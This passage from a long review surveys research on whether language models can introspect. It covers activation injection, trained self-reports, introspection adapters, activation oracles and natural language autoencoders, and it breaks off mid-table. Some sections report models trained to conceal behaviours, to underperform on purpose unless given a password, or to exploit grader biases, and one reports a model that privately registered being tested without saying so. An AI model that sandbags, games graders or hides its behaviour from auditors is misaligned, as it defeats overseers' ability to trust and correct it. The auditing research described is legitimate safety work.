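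Two controls make the result more convincing. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same strength, the models named the position less accurately than chance, so they were not simply detecting a large disturbance. When the researchers put the concept word into the text at one position instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked out that position. This partly answers the worry that models confuse injections with unusual input, although one odd word is a weaker distraction than a prompt full of instructions to obsess about sushi.

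The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produced the reports. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that helped select the position. When they combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position the router heads indicated. When they gave the gate heads their outputs from a run without an injection, the model reported positions less often, even if the router heads still carried the position.

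Zou and colleagues do not treat introspection and anomaly detection as mutually exclusive. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting if its report depends on the change, the change influences the report through the model's internal processing, and the report does not directly translate the change into words. Their task comes closer to meeting the last criterion than a task that asks the model to name the injected concept, because the model answers with the label of a position, which is not a translation of the concept.

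This doesn't satisfy the stricter condition set by Singh and colleagues. A car's dashboard may have one circuit that decides whether to show a tyre warning and another that shows which tyre is flat. Its reports about the car's own state are accurate and useful, but we can explain them without supposing that the dashboard represents itself as having states. Singh and colleagues give the similar example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large. They suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and that researchers can distinguish from simple cues such as activation size. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation and that a model could meet all three criteria and still lack it.

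The mechanism that detects experimenters' injections may also respond to signals that arise in a model's own processing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report such signals and found that components already known to detect injections helped produce the reports. Because the models had extra training, the study draws no conclusion about whether ordinary models have privileged access.

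### Which self-reports have the best support?

The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection". For someone deciding whether to believe a self-report, the important question is whether the report would have changed if the internal state had. By that standard, the best-supported reports name a single thing present in the activations. For example, replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space changed the sport the model named. Reports that something has disturbed the activations, and where, also have causal support, but their reliability varies with the model and the wording of the question. A model's predictions of its own short replies have reasonable support after training, though the model probably makes them by trying out the reply.

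Explanations of method have much weaker support. People also tend to report the results of their thinking better than the process, and when Claude said it carried the 1 to get 95, it was making a claim about process. Asking a model to write its working before it answers can help, but the invented cosine calculation shows that the answer doesn't always depend on the written steps. One can test a particular case by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

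## Can a model be trained to report what it could not report before?

Training can make a language model describe some of its own workings much more accurately. It may do this by giving the model access to knowledge it already uses, or by teaching it a separate copy of the same facts, which it can recite but does not act on. The second case resembles a cyclist who memorises Polanyi's formula for balancing and can then state it, but still balances as she did before.

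### Learning a preference from choices alone

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a task much like the one in the human study of choosing homes. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a flat or Thor choosing a refrigerator. The two options differed in five features, and the researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he likes high ceilings and small flats. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

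The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine choosing as Macbeth and to report how heavily it was weighting each feature. These conversations included no earlier choices from which the model could infer the answer. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

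| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The new characters had not appeared in the training choices, so the models had to decide for them using their own idea of what each would like, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal.

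Common sense doesn't explain the results for the original characters, because before the training on choices, the models' reported weights had almost no correlation with those the trained models used (0.10 and −0.01). The gain on new characters is harder to interpret, because a model can guess Jean Valjean's weights the same way it guesses what he would like, and so could another model trained on the same books. An observer test would show how much of the 0.71 depends on inside knowledge.

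The training on reports can't have supplied the answers for the original characters either, because its examples concerned only characters outside the test. It must have drawn on something the models already held. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose may also have given the models a disposition to state the right weights without introspecting. In that case, the models already had a parallel store before anyone trained them to report.

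### Preferences stored too late to report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first part of this experiment on open models, which let them look for where the preferences were stored. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports. They kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies what each layer does.

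Qwen3 32B learned to make accurate choices long before it learned to report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. In two of them, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

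When the researchers switched off the adapter one layer after another, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately than in the same model at 1,000 steps. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers. This could matter because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the preferences enter the calculation after the layers that prepare a report, the model can still use them to choose but can't report them.

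A further experiment suggests that the choice of layers to train affects accuracy, and that this effect isn't just a side effect of longer training. Qwen3 14B could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained an adapter on all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they restricted the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative.

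Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether choosing and reporting relied on the same weights. They taught the 1,000-step and 3,000-step models one new character at a time, using a small additional adapter for each, and kept 32 matched pairs, each with one clearly inaccurate and one clearly accurate reporter. They estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to each task. In the accurate reporters, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

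Next they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover a given share of the adapter's effect, models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than models that reported inaccurately. This is good evidence that the accurate models' reports drew on much of the same stored preference as their choices, rather than on a fully separate store.

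This evidence is about groups of models, though, and the two groups overlapped. Some models reported accurately even though their choices and reports relied on rather different weights. The researchers suggest that these models may be correct confabulators, which give the right answer through a process unconnected to the choice.

This offers a simple reason why some knowledge stays unreported. The early Qwen3 32B had preferences that were simple enough to state and concentrated enough to use, but it may have computed them too late in its calculation to report them. Consistent with this explanation, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training when it could write out its reasoning first. Perhaps it worked through some hypothetical choices in writing, and its first layer could then read the results as input. The researchers tried this on only one training run and did not establish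 how the writing helped.

The setting was very restricted. Each preference consisted of five numbers that the model had to multiply and add, and the researchers studied adapters rather than whole models. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, also stored its preferences early when it reported accurately, but its reports did not lag behind its choices during training. Nobody has explained why the preferences moved in Qwen. These results are only weak evidence about a doctor's tacit grounds for a diagnosis, which may not come from a list of weights.

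### One adapter for many models

Developers often don't know what a model has learned in training, so they can't write correct reports for it to learn from. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoided this problem by using models whose behaviour they did know. They trained about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a particular behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to produce accurate descriptions rather than invented ones.

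The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter can't have contained a separate store of facts about these models, because its training didn't include them. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and an addition that small could hardly hold the descriptions itself. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the model already had, though they don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

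However, the adapter supplied some of the content itself. With the adapter added, two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose reported doing so in 33% of replies, against about 16% for comparable models that weren't underperforming. But the replies typically claimed that the model underperformed unless the user gave a password, which was true of models in the adapter's training set and false of these two. Many of the behaviours that the original Llama model reported with the adapter were also false and came from the training set. Without other evidence, a reader can't tell which parts of such a report come from the model and which from the adapter.

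The reports also described a model's behaviour better than the reasons for it. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but it never reported that it was trying to please the grader. The adapter also worked better on hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model after making the adapter. It described these in 22% and 26% of replies, compared with 8% and 10% for behaviours that had been in the model all along. The adapter may partly be detecting what has changed in the model since its own training, which would be useful to an auditor but is narrower than self-knowledge.

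### Training a model on the results of interventions

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right report because they had planted the behaviour. For a model's ordinary computations they have to find out what the right report would be. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this largely by intervening. They kept one copy of a model fixed and trained another copy to give three kinds of explanation of it:

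- *What an activation pattern responds to.* If a pattern appears on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct answers here came from existing automated labels, not interventions.
- *What happens if an activation changes.* The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.
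- *Which part of the prompt mattered.* They added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to a multiple-choice question and checked what the model answered without it. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger, more capable Llama 3.1 70B were both trained to describe the 8B model's activation patterns, and the 8B model learned to do it better. With only 0.8% of the training examples, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues take results like these as evidence of privileged access.

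The scores below are out of 100. The first column measures how closely an explainer's descriptions matched the standard labels for new patterns. The second measures how well its descriptions of whole activations predicted where in a text those activations would be strong.

| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels | Prediction from descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76 | 50 |
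| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its activations matched to the smaller model's beforehand | 74 | 34 |

A plainer explanation is that the copy shares the original's internal format. This could let it read the original's activations better than a more capable model can, without any privileged access to the original's internal states. The table supports this, since the predecessor did as well as the model itself, and the larger model improved greatly once the researchers had translated the activations into the larger model's format. Song and colleagues showed the same thing for grammar with near-twin models. Li and colleagues themselves observe that explainers do better the more their activations resemble the target's.

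In the tasks about activation patterns and activation changes, the explainer also received the activations as part of its input. It was reading a supplied state, much as a separate reader model does, rather than reporting a state it was in.

In the task about hints, the explainer saw only text. Qwen3 8B predicted its own answers exactly in 83% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's in 58%. A shared format for activations explains this gap less easily, but self-simulation might explain it, because Qwen could silently work out what it would answer without the hint. Training still made a large practical difference, since before it Qwen was exactly right only 9% of the time and rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer.

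The explainer seems to have learned how to translate activations into words rather than memorised a parallel store of answers, since it had to deal with patterns and questions it had not seen in training. This skill does not depend on the activations being the explainer's own.

### Reporting a state as it happens

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report on their own current activity. (Proprioception is the sense that tells you where your limbs are.) Some language models divide each layer into many parts, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The models were asked, for example, which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". A model could not have learned the answer from ordinary training texts.

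Training a model to report its router's choices also changes its weights, so those choices shift during training. A model trained on outdated answers could improve only by learning which expert usually goes with which word, which would be a parallel store. Geiping therefore computed each correct answer from the same run he was training on, and gave less importance to examples that a table of usual experts would have got right. The models learned to answer most kinds of question. When the router's choice had changed during training, they mostly named the current expert rather than the old one.

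The trained models may still have recalculated the router's decision instead of reading it. When two experts were so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decided between them, a trained model could name one of the two but could only guess which had won. A recalculation would fail in this way, but so would a slightly imprecise reading of the real decision. Geiping also forced the router to use different experts. Reports stayed better than chance under most of these changes, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one. A recalculation would be least able to predict a random replacement, so this result counts somewhat against direct reading. It isn't conclusive, because forcing in the wrong expert disrupts the model and may disrupt its ability to report.

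*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether eight open models without special training could report that someone had altered their activations partway through a run. Stored facts could not have helped them. The models' answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than guessing. Zou and colleagues' models had done better, but on hand-picked concepts. In two of the eight models, a simple classifier that read the activations could tell the runs apart with 96% and 75% accuracy, so those models' activations did contain the information.

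After training, one model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs in a test with new alterations. The weights could not have recorded in advance which runs would be altered, so the model must have been responding to its activations. But the training may have built a new detector, not just connected an existing one to the model's reports.

### How to tell access from a parallel store

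The difference would matter to anyone who relied on the reports after further training. If that training changed a model's choices but not its parallel store, the model would sincerely report preferences it no longer acted on.

The test suggested for the character count would work here too. Suppose a model accurately reports Macbeth's weight for ceiling height as 80. Researchers would reverse the effect of whatever makes the model favor high ceilings when it chooses for Macbeth, without training it on any new reports. If the model then chose low ceilings but still reported 80, its reports would probably rely on a store of information separate from the one behind its choices.

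The researchers would need to choose carefully where to intervene. A change early in the calculation might alter two separate stores at once and make them look like one. A change at the last step could swap the model's answers without altering its preference, and then an unchanged report would be correct. So they would have to try several layers, and also run the opposite test, changing what drives the report to see whether the choices follow. Atkinson and colleagues came close to this when they switched on the parts that mattered for one task and tested the other, but they did not reverse a particular preference and check that the report reversed too. Training the model on new choices would be a weaker test, because it could update both stores.

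Asking a model about a passing state, such as a mood or an intention, can distort the measurement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with patterns in the models' activations that tracked those qualities in what the models wrote. Where ratings and patterns were clearly related, patterns measured just after the question explained about 14% of the variation in ratings, but those measured before it explained only 2%. Even a question about the length of the previous reply shifted the patterns substantially. If trainers scored a model's reports against activations recorded after the question, they could teach it to describe a state that the question had produced.

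## Can a second model read out what the first cannot say?

Asking a model about its own state can change that state. Researchers can avoid this by using an activation reader, a second model trained to put the first model's activations into words or to answer questions about them. They run the first model on ordinary text without asking it to describe itself, save some of its activations, and give them to the reader.

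### Putting questions to activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer any question about a set of activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question in plain English, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Near the start of the oracle's own calculation, software adds one saved activation at each placeholder:

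new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, and the oracle's remaining layers process the result as they would ordinary text.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- *Predicting words* (600,000 examples). Given activations from a stretch of text, the oracle had to produce the words just before or after it.
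- *Yes-or-no questions* (336,000). These asked about properties such as a sentence's tense or whether a statement was true.
- *Questions about instructions* (64,000). The activations came from conversations in which the model was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about how it was behaving.

An oracle could do well on much of this by recovering the original text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on models that had learned something new in further training. The oracles had trained only on the original models, so neither their weights nor the text contained the answers.

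| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that a model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best other tool that looks inside the model |
| An instruction that a model decodes from scrambled text and follows | 59% | 52% for the best such tool |
| Facts about an invented person, given only the person's name | About 14% | About 5% for a copy of the model without oracle training |

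The last row is for open models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results show that a reader can extract information that isn't in the text, but they are weaker evidence that it can extract tacit knowledge. The models in the first two rows had been trained to withhold the information. The models in the third row could name over 80% of the facts when asked directly, far more than the oracles recovered.

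The oracles also guess. Nobody trained them to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when they have little to go on.

### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read out a model's activations without asking questions about them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

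1. Run the original model on a text, save its activation at one token (often about two-thirds of the way through the layers) and rescale it to length 1. Call it h.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt in place of one token. The first copy, called the verbalizer, writes four or five short snippets describing it.
3. Give the snippets to the second copy, called the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It produces its own estimate, ĥ.
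4. Measure the error, which is the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Adjust both copies. Gradient descent moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to h, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

This stage doesn't require correct descriptions, so researchers can train on any text. But to get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. Without this step, some early runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

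The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The score rose to between 0.3 and 0.4 with the summaries alone, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 with the full training.

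Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does next. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", but before it wrote the second, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. In about half of the trials, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

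An unprompted description can also reveal something nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An oracle would have needed a question about Russian, and it could have guessed its answer from that question.

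### Why a close match does not make the text true

During training, the reward depends on the distance between two lists of numbers, and nothing checks whether a sentence is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) therefore argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about descriptions of people. At a party, "the man drinking a martini" may direct you to the right guest even if his glass contains water.

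Verbalizers produce descriptions like this. One that was given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name was wrong, but it would still have pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The test used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B and 40 real conversations. For each conversation, it treated the verbalizer's own text as the correct account. The reconstructor turned this account and its rivals into activations, and whichever came closer to the real activation won.

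The correct account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of activations from other conversations. Another model then rewrote the correct account to make one, two or four of its claims false, keeping at least 96% of its words. The correct account beat these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. It won 60% of the time against versions with one false claim, and the margin of error included 50%.

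In one conversation about trademark compliance, the rival differed only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor's error is the angle between its reconstruction and the real activation. On average, a rival with one false claim increased this error by only 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The error was already about 22 degrees, so the reconstruction could hardly be used to detect a single wrong word.

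The test favours the autoencoder in one respect, because the reconstructor's estimates were compared with the real activation, which a person reading the text never sees. But Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original text was true. If some of its claims were already false, some comparisons were between two false claims, which would by itself push the result towards 50%. The finding that a false word barely affects the reconstruction doesn't depend on this assumption, and it is enough to show that the reward does little to train the verbalizer to get such details right.

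### How much do readers invent?

A great deal of what a second model reads out is probably made up. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

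The 76% to 93% of claims counted as unsupported may include correct ones, since a correct statement about what the model was about to write would not appear in the source text. The descriptions were still useful enough for another model, given nothing else, to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates more than 96% of the time. Even the mangled names above show that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of them have endings similar to that of "Grizzell".

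More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and a false claim on the right theme can still help reconstruction. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

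They advise people to trust a description's themes more than its details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules come from checking claims about the text. But the main reason to build such a reader is to learn what the model was thinking, and nobody can check claims about that by rereading the text.

Suspicion of being tested is the best-studied example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each of many Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts and looked for descriptions that referred to an evaluation. They found at least one in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the share was 4%. The share fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated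 with being tested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the readings track a real difference inside the model but doubt that they show the model holds a belief. A state that registered only the artificial style of a prompt, or the format of a known benchmark, would produce the same readings. This objection is hard to dismiss for prompts that look like exam questions. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text, a stronger claim than these checks can support.

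### Two attempts to reduce invention

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and a correct description narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, and so is the average of all four directions. A reconstructor that must give a single best estimate therefore does no better with the description than without it, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

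Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the blur. For example, if the blurred copy narrows a direction to north or east, a description that narrows it to east or west is enough to identify east. On three open models, the descriptions remained about as useful as those from ordinary training and had fewer writing defects. Invented detail still increased, but more slowly. The reward still measures how well the text predicts an activation, so an unsupported claim can earn a reward if it helps the prediction, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

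In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took a more direct approach in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. After 500 rounds of ordinary training on Qwen3 8B, they added 50 rounds in which a language model compared the descriptions with the source text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Claims that could be checked against the source text became substantially more accurate. Most other measures held steady, although the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer's text became vague and hedged, which made false claims easier to avoid.

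A judge that sees only the source text can't correct claims about the model's thinking. The extra training may teach the verbalizer to be more careful in general, or only about what the judge can check. Checkable claims would improve in either case, so we can't tell from that improvement which one happened.

### Reading what the model fails to report

Bazzani and Mossing also tested directly whether a reader can supply something that a model cannot state. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen saw either the document or only a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight activations that Qwen had produced while reading it. Across 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

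This is the clearest evidence that a reader can bring out content in the third grade of reportability, which is available only after training or with an outside reader. It isn't conclusive, because the verbalizer has had training that Qwen lacks and may have worked out an author's native language from clues in the activation rather than finding the answer there. Bazzani and Mossing also didn't show that Qwen used these attributes, though they chose them because they could plausibly help a model predict the next word. Information that is present but doesn't affect what Qwen does would not count as tacit knowledge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so one model may be able to report easily what another needs a reader to bring out.

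Reader models have done less well at identifying why a model gave an answer. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen saw 30 exam questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, then checked whether a description of Qwen's activation revealed the mark's influence. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that a single activation may hold little information about what the model would have answered in other circumstances.

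### What reading costs

Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Qwen3 8B, and 90 chip-hours on the related H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. Training an autoencoder takes more, even for Gemma 3 27B, which is smaller than the Llama model. The reinforcement learning alone ran for a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 580 chip-hours. It raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

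Running an autoencoder is the bigger obstacle. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and it is as large as the model it reads. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which parts of a longer transcript to read.

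Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This works for only some content. Signs that Qwen had made up a fact were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the stretch became longer than the passage. A secret word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted it.

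### One input at a time

An activation reader describes what a model computed on a particular text, usually at one position and often at one layer. It can report knowledge stored in the weights only if the model uses that knowledge when processing the text. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could sometimes name an invented person's favourite food after the model had read "My name is Maria Silva". There is no reason to expect the same fact in the model's activations when it reads a recipe or a football report, although its weights still store it.

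Knowledge that seems to come from the activation may also come from the reader's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in automated graders. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" But they had built the verbalizer from the same model, so it had learned from the documents too. The activation may have contained the study's name, or only enough information for the verbalizer to supply the name from its own weights. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by building their oracles from models that had never learned the relevant facts.

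The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions include. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of Haiku mentioned biased graders, but those from one trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned particular biases. A second model that describes a single activation also can't show how the first model combines activations across layers, as Claude does when it adds two numbers by separate routes.

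The verbalizer may be unable to report some content. A model can have a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave differently. Other tools can detect the trigger in the model's activations, but the model may be unable to put it into words. Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, it may inherit the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and report that it hasn't yet been an obstacle in their audits, but an audit that relied on the verbalizer alone could miss such a trigger.

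## What does it cost to turn tacit knowledge into a report that can be checked?

Making tacit knowledge reportable takes more than computing power. Even a perfect activation reader could produce a report that nobody could use, because a full report may be too long to take in and a shorter one may be less accurate. Training a system to report may require right answers that nobody has, and people may need to check more of the report than they have time for.

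### Ten thousand weak cues

The models that learned Macbeth's taste in flats could report it in five numbers. Anyone can check those numbers against his choices and use them to guess what he would think of another flat. Suppose instead that a judgement adds up 10,000 cues, each with its own weight, and that recording a weight takes 4 bits (enough for 16 levels). The complete report would take only 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, but reading it out at one weight per second would take nearly three hours, and no listener could take all the weights into account.

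A short summary would be enough if twenty of the cues carried nearly all the weight, but not if the weight were spread evenly. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 51% of the time, independently of the others, and the system goes with the majority.

| Cues used | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A listener would reasonably dismiss any one of these cues as little better than chance. A system could therefore be right 98% of the time and still be unable to give a short, honest reason that would convince anyone.

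Real judgements may not work this way. Even when a judgement depends on many weights, the report can be short if the weights follow a pattern, because the system can report the pattern instead. Llama uses a great many weights to add, but a small table of remainders describes much of what they do. The report needs all 40,000 bits only if the weights have no pattern and the listener needs every weight.

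### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Sometimes a listener wants a guarantee that a system works as described. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how the length of such a guarantee affects its strength. They trained 151 tiny networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attended far more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copied whatever they attended to.

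The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The longest proof doesn't use the explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. For even shorter proofs, the researchers also used what they had learned about attention to group similar cases, and treated every case in a group as if it were the worst one.

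| What the proof checks | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Groups of cases, judged by the worst | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

All three rows describe the same networks, whose actual accuracy averages 99.92%. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's tables of weights separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst possible combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

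Proofs of about the same length guaranteed anything from almost nothing to 70%, and explanations that matched the network more closely tended to support stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to test explanations of a network's mechanism, however those explanations were produced.

"It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good report for someone who wants to understand these networks, because it is short and nearly always true. Someone who wants to know how often the network fails needs a much longer report. The same figures may not hold for large models, since these networks had a single layer and a very simple task.

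### What written criteria miss

If people act on a simplified report instead of the original judgement, they may make worse decisions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues estimated how much worse. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million human judgements of those texts. The judgements were real decisions, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, whether programmers adopted a change to their code, and how many readers voted for a joke.

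For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers built three kinds of predictor:

- *Verifiable.* This one uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a change to some code breaks a test that it used to pass.
- *Articulable.* This one adds criteria written in words, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion for stories is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.
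- *Full.* This one trains on the texts and the human judgements directly, and also sees the scores from the other checks.

Each predictor's score is how often it ranked a text that people had preferred above one that they had not. Guessing would score 50%. For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the articulable predictor scored 66.5% and the full one 79.2%. The written criteria captured 16.5 of the 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. The other 43% is called the articulability gap. The verifiability gap is the difference between the first two predictors.

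| Field | Share of predictable preference that written criteria missed |
|---|---|
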